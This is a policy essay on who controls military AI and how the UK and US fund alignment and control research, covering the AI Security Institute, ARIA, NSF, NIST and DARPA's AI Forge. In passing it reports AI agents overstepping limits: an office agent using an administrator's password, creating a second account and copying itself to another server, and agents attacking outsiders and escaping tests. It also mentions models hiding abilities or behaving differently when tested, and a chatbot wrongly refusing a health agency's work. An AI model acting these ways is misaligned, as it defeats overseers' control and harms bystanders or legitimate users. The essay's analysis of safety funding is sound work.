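An AI system that did exactly what its chain of command intended would carry out mistaken and unlawful orders too. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, which gives civilians some protection. A perfectly obedient system would not provide that protection, but commanders would see a system that sometimes refuses orders as unreliable.

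Refusals are hard to get right because a safeguard that makes sense for anonymous members of the public can get in the way of an official with a legitimate job. In a minor episode in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that anyone acted in bad faith.

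Trump's memorandum does limit the people giving orders. It prohibits using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders responsible for what happens. The privacy campaign group EPIC dismissed the civil liberties language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations raised the more specific problem that the memorandum does not settle whether the company, the executive's own lawyers, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. A system can be fully controllable whichever of them is right about the law.

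Control by commanders is still desirable. A military agent that nobody can stop endangers its own side and everyone else, and Thayer is right that voters can remove a government but not a software company's directors. Anthropic's limits were also contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. But control only moves the decision to the person giving the orders. Two rival forces with perfectly obedient AI could still start a war by misjudging each other, and they might have less time to correct the mistake.

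### What military buyers have reason to pay for

Militaries are most likely to fund research on failures that would show up in the field, such as agents that break down in unfamiliar conditions, obey an enemy's hidden instructions, misread orders or continue after being recalled. Much of this research would also benefit civilians, since an agent that reliably stops and asks when its access runs out would be as useful in an office as in a military headquarters.

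The Pentagon has less reason to pay to address problems that arise before a system is delivered. A contract clause about delivered systems would not have covered the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. The Pentagon also does not suffer most of the damage when an agent follows its instructions and harms bystanders.

Gradual loss of control also gets little attention. Hegseth's memo calls for redesigning the department's processes around AI and measures progress partly by how much people use AI. It has no measure of whether officers could still do the work if they had to turn the system off.

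Deceptive models are a harder case. Commanders have good reason to fear a system that behaves well in tests and differently in war, but finding one could take scarce specialists months, and the strategy gives officials 30 days. If military testers did find one, civilian customers using the same model might not hear about it. NSPM-11 calls for publishing even the new test methods only "where appropriate".

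## UK public funding for alignment research

In Britain, civilian bodies pay for some of the alignment research that a military buyer has little reason to fund. The main ones are the AI Security Institute, which employs its own researchers and runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. Both have funded alignment research since the institute changed its name, but most of the spending ministers announce for AI security goes to other things.

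### The institute's budget

The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, started with £100 million in 2023. In June 2025, four months after the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, the government awarded it £240 million in the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for getting economic benefits from AI.

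The Spending Review award of £240 million would be £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four. The institute's own figure of £66 million a year is within that range. In October 2026 the Treasury promised another £120 million, half the size of the Spending Review award. Its announcement gave no period for the new money, so the annual increase is unclear.

It is also unclear how much of this goes to alignment. The AI Security Institute's website lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" together as solutions it wants to advance, and does not break down its spending. In October 2026 the institute advertised eight openings, including one in its Alignment team to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks from AI agents. The others included posts in chemical and biological risks, human influence, and cyber and autonomous systems. The vacancies do not show how large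 the alignment team was.

Even the institute might find it hard to calculate the share of its spending that goes to alignment research. Its investigation of Mythos 5 was alignment research, but it began with a cyber test and reused much of that test's material, so the computing costs could reasonably be counted under either category.

### The Alignment Project

The clearest evidence of money specifically for alignment is the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Leads the Way with £15m AI Alignment Project* lists nine partners:

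- **Public and research bodies:** the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, UK Research and Innovation (the main British funder of university research) and ARIA.
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.
- **Other private backers:** Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

The £15 million equals a little under a quarter of the institute's annual funding, but that figure is not a usable estimate of the share that goes to alignment. Partners supplied part of the money, the recipients will probably spend it over several years, and the institute also pays its own alignment staff.

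OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the government put the fund at £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced its 60 grants. Grants ranged from about £50,000 to £1 million. An equal split of the whole fund would have given each project £450,000, enough to employ a small university team for two or three years.

The institute invited proposals from fields including computational complexity, game theory, learning theory, cryptography, cognitive science and interpretability. Complexity theorists, for example, study how a checker with limited abilities can verify the claims of someone much more capable. A person who could never solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute. Alignment researchers want to know which of an AI system's claims people could check in a similar way, and whether the system could exploit the claims they can't check.

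Game theorists can study when an agent would gain by hiding its abilities from the people testing it. This work doesn't need a simulated company network or a security clearance, so a grant fund can bring in mathematicians and economists who would not apply for a job at a security institute.

It is too early to judge the fund by its results, because the recipients had worked for less than a year by December 2026 and theoretical research often takes longer to produce a paper. The best-known British alignment findings of 2026, on why Mythos 5 attacked real people, came from the institute's own staff.

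### Safeguarded AI

ARIA has a separate programme, Safeguarded AI, for which it originally set aside £59 million. It aims to let an AI system act only when the system can prove that its plan is safe. Researchers first write a mathematical model of the setting and a precise statement of what must never happen there. The AI system must then prove that its plan stays within those limits, and a much simpler program checks the proof before the plan goes ahead.

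Under this scheme, the office agent could not have used the administrator's password if its limits had included a rule against using other people's credentials. The proof would hold whatever the agent's motives. But it would cover only dangers someone had written down, and the office staff had not thought to mention passwords. A model of a whole company, with its employees and suppliers, would also be far harder to write than a model of one machine.

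According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the teams work on category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification (proving that software does what its specification requires) and how such systems would fit into organisations. *Opportunity seeds* describes ARIA's smaller grants in the same research area.

ARIA is better protected than the institute from a change in political language, because Parliament created it by statute. The government promised ARIA at least £1 billion in the 2025 Spending Review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That money covers everything ARIA funds, and most of its programmes are unrelated to alignment.

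### What the Budget's £500 million covers

On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget of 28 October had added £500 million for tests of the most advanced AI models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for councils, schools and hospitals. The money was not all for safety research, though anyone who heard the figure alongside the Prime Minister's promise to keep humans in control of AI could easily have thought so.

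The statement did not break the figure down. The items below come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, and City AM's Budget-day report, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026).

| Item | Amount | Bearing on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | None directly |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Some, but the alignment share is not public |
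| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Indirect, since it finds software flaws that any intruder could use |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Indirect, and it puts more AI agents to work |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Direct, but for monitoring and response |
| Cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities | £24m | Indirect |
| Total | £479m | |

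Without the biosecurity money, the total is only £314 million. The government therefore probably counted biosecurity in its £500 million, although the Prime Minister's Office did not mention it. The institute's £120 million is about a quarter of the £500 million, and an unknown part of it goes to alignment research. The Treasury described the £120 million as paying for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention alignment.

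The National Agentic Security Unit is the item that comes closest to addressing loss of control. Koopman says its task is to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, which would include the office agent's second account and the copy on another server. But the unit's work starts after an agent has misbehaved, so researchers who want to train agents not to misbehave would have to seek funding from the institute or ARIA. It is unclear whether the £40 million adds to the £115 million that Narayan had already announced for biosecurity and agent incidents.

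The National Cyber Shield could increase the need for alignment research because it will use AI agents to protect critical infrastructure. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) noted that the Treasury had not specified how far the Shield's tools would act without human oversight. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had co-signed advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out defending the power grid. The government may have good reasons to depart from this advice, since attackers will use AI agents too, but it would then need evidence about how its own agents behave when something blocks them.

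Stan lists £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute and £18 million for a chip design academy, each more than the Alignment Project had at launch.

### Whether the security label protected the money

The UK AI Security Institute continued to fund alignment research after changing its name from the AI Safety Institute. It launched the Alignment Project five months after the change, and the project's total budget has since grown. In a launch statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said alignment had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one", and described that work as safeguarding national security and protecting the public from the most serious risks.

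The national security label may have protected the research from cuts. A Treasury official looking for savings will probably find it harder to cut something that ministers call national security than something they call AI ethics. The 2026 increase also came when money was short. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) cites a forecast that debt interest would cost an average of £14 billion a year more than had been expected in the spring.

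But nobody has shown that the security label saved alignment funding from a cut. The 2025 award came from a growth programme. By October 2026 there had also been several real cases of agents attacking outsiders, and ministers might have funded the work whatever it was called. The American institute received a security remit in the same year but gets only $10 million a year, so the label is clearly not enough by itself to secure large funding.

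The label has also affected how people understand the research. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that misalignment could be "intentional", as when an attacker subverts an AI system, and gave examples including poisoned training data and prompt injection. The institute assigns such attacks to its Safeguards team. A reader could reasonably think that the Alignment Project mainly funded work to stop hackers.

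There is little sign that applicants have had to present their work as security research. The launch announcement, as Infosecurity Magazine reported it, was about making AI systems work as intended and did not require applicants to show a use in defence, policing or cyber security. The range of subjects also suggests this, since a proof about what a weak checker can verify has no obvious use in policing. Reviewers may still have favoured proposals with a security angle, but that is a guess.

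A more likely problem is competition for the next round of funding. Ministers reported in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that two pilot projects had found and fixed more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. An alignment team has no equivalent number to give the Treasury, and its most useful result in a given year might be that a promising training method doesn't work.

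In the same announcement, the government said ministers might strengthen the cyber security bill to address risks including loss of control, and might introduce ways to report near misses. It also promised details of support for AI verification, which checks developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Both could help alignment researchers, because incident reports would give them real cases to study and verification needs some of the same methods as their own work. But the government had not specified an amount of funding for either.

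### Company money in a public fund

Anthropic helped fund the Alignment Project from the beginning, and OpenAI joined later. The institute tests both companies' models, and a model from each was involved in its July 2026 incident.

There is a fair case for taking money from AI developers. They create much of the risk and will profit from methods that reduce it, so taxpayers should not have to pay for all the research. The grants also go to people outside the companies, who can usually publish what they find. When OpenAI joined, it said its contribution would not influence how the institute chose projects.

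Funders may discourage researchers from publishing bad news about them. The institute's record is reassuring so far, since it published damaging findings about models from both companies while they were supporting its fund. University researchers are in a weaker position. If a grant holder discovered that one of Anthropic's training methods teaches models to hide sabotage, confirming it might require access to unreleased models that only Anthropic can give. The researcher might also hope for a second grant from a fund that Anthropic supports. These incentives could lead the researcher to word the paper more cautiously, even if nobody made a threat.

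Companies can also shape research through what they give. The Treasury expects up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to support its new £100 million biosecurity laboratory, so the credits could be worth twice the public money at list price. Credits cost a company less than that to provide, and a laboratory can't spend them on a rival's models or on salaries. This would matter more in alignment research than in biology, because alignment researchers study the models themselves. If most of the free access came from two developers, researchers would learn much more about those developers' models than about others.

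The institute could easily fix some of this by publishing what each partner gave, in cash and in kind, and keeping company staff out of decisions on individual grants. Replacing the donations with a compulsory levy on developers would end the dependence on goodwill, but it would need legislation. Until then, a company that dislikes the results can stop contributing.

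## US federal funding for alignment and interpretability research

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in most fields outside medicine, ran the closest American equivalent to Britain's Alignment Project. The NSF had planned to spend $20 million on the programme over two years, and took the last applications in January 2024, more than a year before the US institute changed its name. A defence agency now runs the main federal programme for alignment research, while the US institute still gets about $10 million a year from Congress.

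### What the government funded before 2025

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered grants of up to $1.5 million for up to four years of research on making machine-learning systems safe. NSF wanted to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", a good short description of misalignment. Applicants could also propose ways of interpreting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that outside testing would miss. NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, whereas the US institute's 2025 remit had nearly the opposite emphasis.

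Open Philanthropy, a charity, helped fund the programme, recommending a $5 million grant to NSF. If that money was part of the $20 million, taxpayers provided at most three-quarters of the total. The forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, which told safety researchers about the programme, said the programme had taken a year to negotiate.

Much of the money went to fairly conventional engineering. In one round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, several of them on self-driving cars, robots or power systems. Only two were explicitly about generative AI or text-like output. Harvard researchers wanted mathematical assurances that such systems would not stray from their intended behaviour, and a team from UCLA and Illinois included alignment with human values among its aims. If the money had been split equally among the 11 projects, those two would have received about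 $2 million together. The other nine were also safety research, but a method for keeping a car on the road in unfamiliar weather may not help detect whether a language model is concealing something.

The Pentagon spent far more on what it called trustworthy AI. DARPA, which ran the Explainable AI programme until 2021, announced a campaign called AI Next in 2018. The campaign was worth more than $2 billion across roughly 50 programmes, according to *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications. The budget request for fiscal 2025 included $310 million for its successor, AI Forward.

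These totals cannot be used to estimate alignment spending, because "trustworthy" also covers protection against attackers. DARPA's GARD programme, which ended in early 2024, built defences against people who try to fool AI systems. In March 2025 the agency invited proposals for another programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025).

The US institute started small. Congress allotted up to $10 million to set it up in fiscal 2024, when its name still included "safety".

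### The US institute's budget in fiscal 2026 and 2027

For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Trump administration proposed deep cuts across science. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $831.9 million for the institute's parent agency, a decrease of about $628 million. The administration also wanted to cut NSF's budget by more than half, but Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*.

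*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The $1.85 billion Congress gave NIST overall looks like a large increase, but it included $663 million for projects that members of Congress had picked, including construction outside the agency. NIST (2026) planned to protect its priorities, including AI, and make savings elsewhere.

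NIST's AI work fared better in funding than most of the agency's other work. Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and allotted up to $10 million to the former US AI Safety Institute, according to Federal Budget IQ. The institute had dropped "safety" from its name by then, but its allotment was the same as in its first year.

Published figures for the institute's budget differ because they count different things. Congress appropriated $10 million. NIST puts the institute's base budget at $11 million. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for this year includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

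The loan also explains why comparisons with Britain vary. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer wrote that the UK institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, consistent with the £66 million a year that the UK institute reports. These ratios compare the two offices, not the two countries' total spending. The British office runs a grant fund for outside alignment researchers, while in the United States DARPA and NSF have funded such research.

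NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested another $16 million for the institute, for a total of $27 million, and 34 new posts. This was the only programme increase in the agency's request, which would have cut quantum science by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million. The request makes it unlikely that the administration wanted to deprive the institute of funds.

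None of the new money was explicitly for alignment. NIST wanted $11 million for rapid tests of models' capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security, and the other $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST's examples of testing covered cyber, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models. The 34 posts included two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations and five AI research scientists, but no job title mentioned alignment or interpretability. A research scientist could work on either if the director agreed. The average salary would be about $146,000, which would make it hard to recruit alignment researchers from AI companies.

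NIST proposed to judge the spending by the number of reports on frontier models that the institute publishes. The target for fiscal 2027 was eight reports with the funding increase and four without it. This is a poor measure of alignment research, because the British investigation of Mythos 5 took far more work than a routine capability test but would also count as one report. Within months, officials told the institute to pause its public reports on models. If the pause lasts, the institute could miss even the lower target.

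Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-June, when Gates and Szakal reported that a House proposal would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration wanted. By August, according to ABC News, OpenAI had asked policymakers to increase funding for the institute, which tests OpenAI and other companies.

### AI Forge

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a programme with the US institute and NSF to advance AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA announced the resulting programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. In January it had held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the research problems.

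DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 of these problems, five under each heading. It defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which most researchers would call alignment. The UK institute uses "control" more narrowly, to mean containing models that may be misaligned.

Several of the problems are clearly alignment research:

- **Unintended goals.** DARPA wants models that stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high. It names two ways in which training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing, as they would if they rewarded an office agent only for finished updates. In goal misgeneralisation, behaviour that worked in training fails in a new situation.
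- **Untrustworthy agents.** Researchers are to design sandboxes on the assumption that an agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's.
- **Tests that models recognise.** DARPA wants evaluations that still predict behaviour when an agent can tell it is in a test, and that probe for deception and for goals that drift.
- **Explaining a sequence of actions.** When an agent departs from what its operator intended, interpretability tools should produce testable explanations of why. An investigator could use such a tool to work out why an agent had copied a file of credentials.

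The five problems under adversarial robustness are mostly about attackers, such as people who poison training data or turn one agent against others.

The total funding is much less clear. Matthew Marge, the programme manager, told universities in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that projects would cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. DARPA wrote in its request for information that it expected to make several awards each year. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, gives a first-cycle cap of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads but not cloud computing.

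Universities sent DARPA nearly 130 responses to its request, though they had only three weeks to reply. In August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first cycle later closed, and the organisers prepared a second with a fourth heading, "AI Assurance", according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. One of the new problems is how to control AI systems that do their own research and development, which is close to what the British institute's directors warned the Prime Minister about in November.

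The programme limits each university to one proposal per cycle, so an alignment group may have to compete with colleagues who work on data poisoning. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. A governing council picks the winners, and the non-profit Riverside Research manages the awards. The programme is not secret, and the organisers expect results to be released under permissive open-source licences, which would let civilian companies and foreign researchers use them.

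### What counts as alignment spending

Federal accounts don't have a line for alignment. A project on whether an agent pursues the goal its operator set could be labeled control, robustness, assurance or trustworthy AI, depending on the agency and the year. *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide*, a general call for proposals from the DARPA office that runs AI Forge, uses "assured", "trustworthy" and "understandable". Researchers know these labels and can rename their proposals to fit. Searching grant titles for "alignment" would therefore miss relevant work, and adding "robustness" would bring in a lot of unrelated research on cameras and drones.

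DARPA has also rearranged its budget lines. According to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026), two lines new in fiscal 2026, for $445 million and $974 million, absorbed earlier projects and so show zero for previous years. Together they make up about 82 per cent of the programme's $1.73 billion request, as listed in HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*. The large increase in those lines is therefore mostly an accounting change.

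The largest figures are the least useful for measuring this funding. *Pentagon AI Budget Hits $13 Billion* (Cummings, 2026) reports a fiscal 2026 request of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems and attributes about a third of it to DARPA. That share seems to come from dividing DARPA's entire $4.5 billion budget by the total, although the agency also funds research unrelated to AI.

An agency's spending in a given year can differ from its appropriation, even when the appropriation is clearly labelled. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million. With the money left over, it expected to commit $70 million in fiscal 2026, when its appropriation was $56 million. Its expected commitments for 2026 were more than 80 per cent higher than its 2025 commitments, although its appropriation grew by only a tenth.

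The estimates below leave out all defence and intelligence research except AI Forge, because nobody outside the agencies could tell which part is relevant. They assume AI Forge makes ten awards a year, a generous reading of "several", each at the first-cycle cap of $1.5 million.

| What the estimate counts | Before the institute's renaming | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low: announced awards for research on the behaviour of generative AI | About $2m, in one NSF round | None by August 2026 |
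| Middle: the full budgets of the NSF programme, AI Forge and the US institute | $20m a year | Up to $30m |
| High: as above, but with all of NIST's AI budget instead of the institute's alone | $61m a year | Up to $76m |

The "before" column combines NSF's planned spending for 2024 with NIST's figures for 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 column includes the institute's loan. The high estimate is too high because it counts all of NIST's work on AI measurement as alignment research. The low estimate omits the work of the institute's own alignment staff. A figure below $30 million seems most plausible for 2026, and much of that depends on AI Forge awards that DARPA may not have made until the next fiscal year.

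### Whether the security framing cut the money or moved it

The dates do not fit well with the claim that a government preoccupied with security stopped paying for alignment research in 2025. NSF had planned its programme for two years from the start, and the final deadline passed a year before Trump returned to office. The US institute kept its full appropriation when the institute was renamed, and the administration then asked Congress to more than double its budget. The proposed cuts to NSF would have hurt alignment researchers, but they would also have hurt researchers in other fields, such as astronomy, and Congress rejected most of the cuts.

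The evidence supports the claim better on the purpose of the money than on the amount. The 2027 request tied the institute's growth to hacking, weapons, Chinese models and free speech, priorities that closely follow its remit. Under a broader remit, some of those 34 posts might have gone to people who test what models do without instructions. NSF also did not renew its programme in the form that had excluded work on adversaries. Instead, it put new money into other AI research, including an announced $100 million for a group of national AI institutes whose subjects range from materials science to education.

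A rival claim is that the money moved to defence agencies, as the research topics certainly did. NSF's 2023 programme and AI Forge both cover interpretability and systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, but DARPA leads AI Forge, and 11 of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists are military or intelligence bodies. The other two are NSF and the US institute.

There is much less evidence that money moved from NSF to DARPA. The budgets show no transfer, and DARPA was already funding research on explaining AI decisions in 2017. More than two years passed between NSF's last deadline and DARPA's first request for information. During those years, university researchers who relied on federal grants for this work had few obvious places to apply, while AI agents became capable enough to escape from tests.

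The best-supported account is that the security framing gave alignment research a new sponsor but put it in the same programme as defences against attackers, which NSF had kept out. Military officers have their own good reasons to want controllable systems, and their interest may protect the research in a Congress that spends freely on defence. A one-year project suits improving a monitoring tool better than it suits theory, for which NSF's four-year grants allowed more time. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which included Marge's letter, called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

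If the government had still described its task as AI safety, it might have responded to the escapes of summer 2026 with a large civilian research fund. It might equally have kept the institute's funding at $10 million, as Congress did under both of the institute's names.

### Charities and companies

Private donors have funded this field for as long as the federal government has. Open Philanthropy's $5 million was a quarter of what NSF planned to spend. The charity has since become Coefficient Giving, the main funder of Transformer, which is one of the publications arguing that the US institute needs more money.

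Companies probably spend more on alignment than any of the estimates of federal funding except perhaps the highest, but they seldom publish the figures. A team of 100 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year would cost $50 million a year, before any computing. Companies' publicly known gifts to universities are mostly much smaller. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) announced that the company Mace AI would pay for one doctoral student to work on interpretability and safety.

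Companies can contribute large sums when the research also helps their business. NVIDIA, which sells the chips that most AI runs on, contributed $77 million and NSF $75 million to develop open AI models for scientists. Interpretability researchers may benefit because they can examine an open model's internals without asking its developer.

AI Forge does not guarantee researchers access to the internal workings of the most advanced models. In the first cycle, researchers use models and computing power through the cloud and do not host them on their own machines, according to GovSignals. That is enough to study how an agent behaves over a long task, but a university team studying what happens inside a closed model would still need its developer to provide access.
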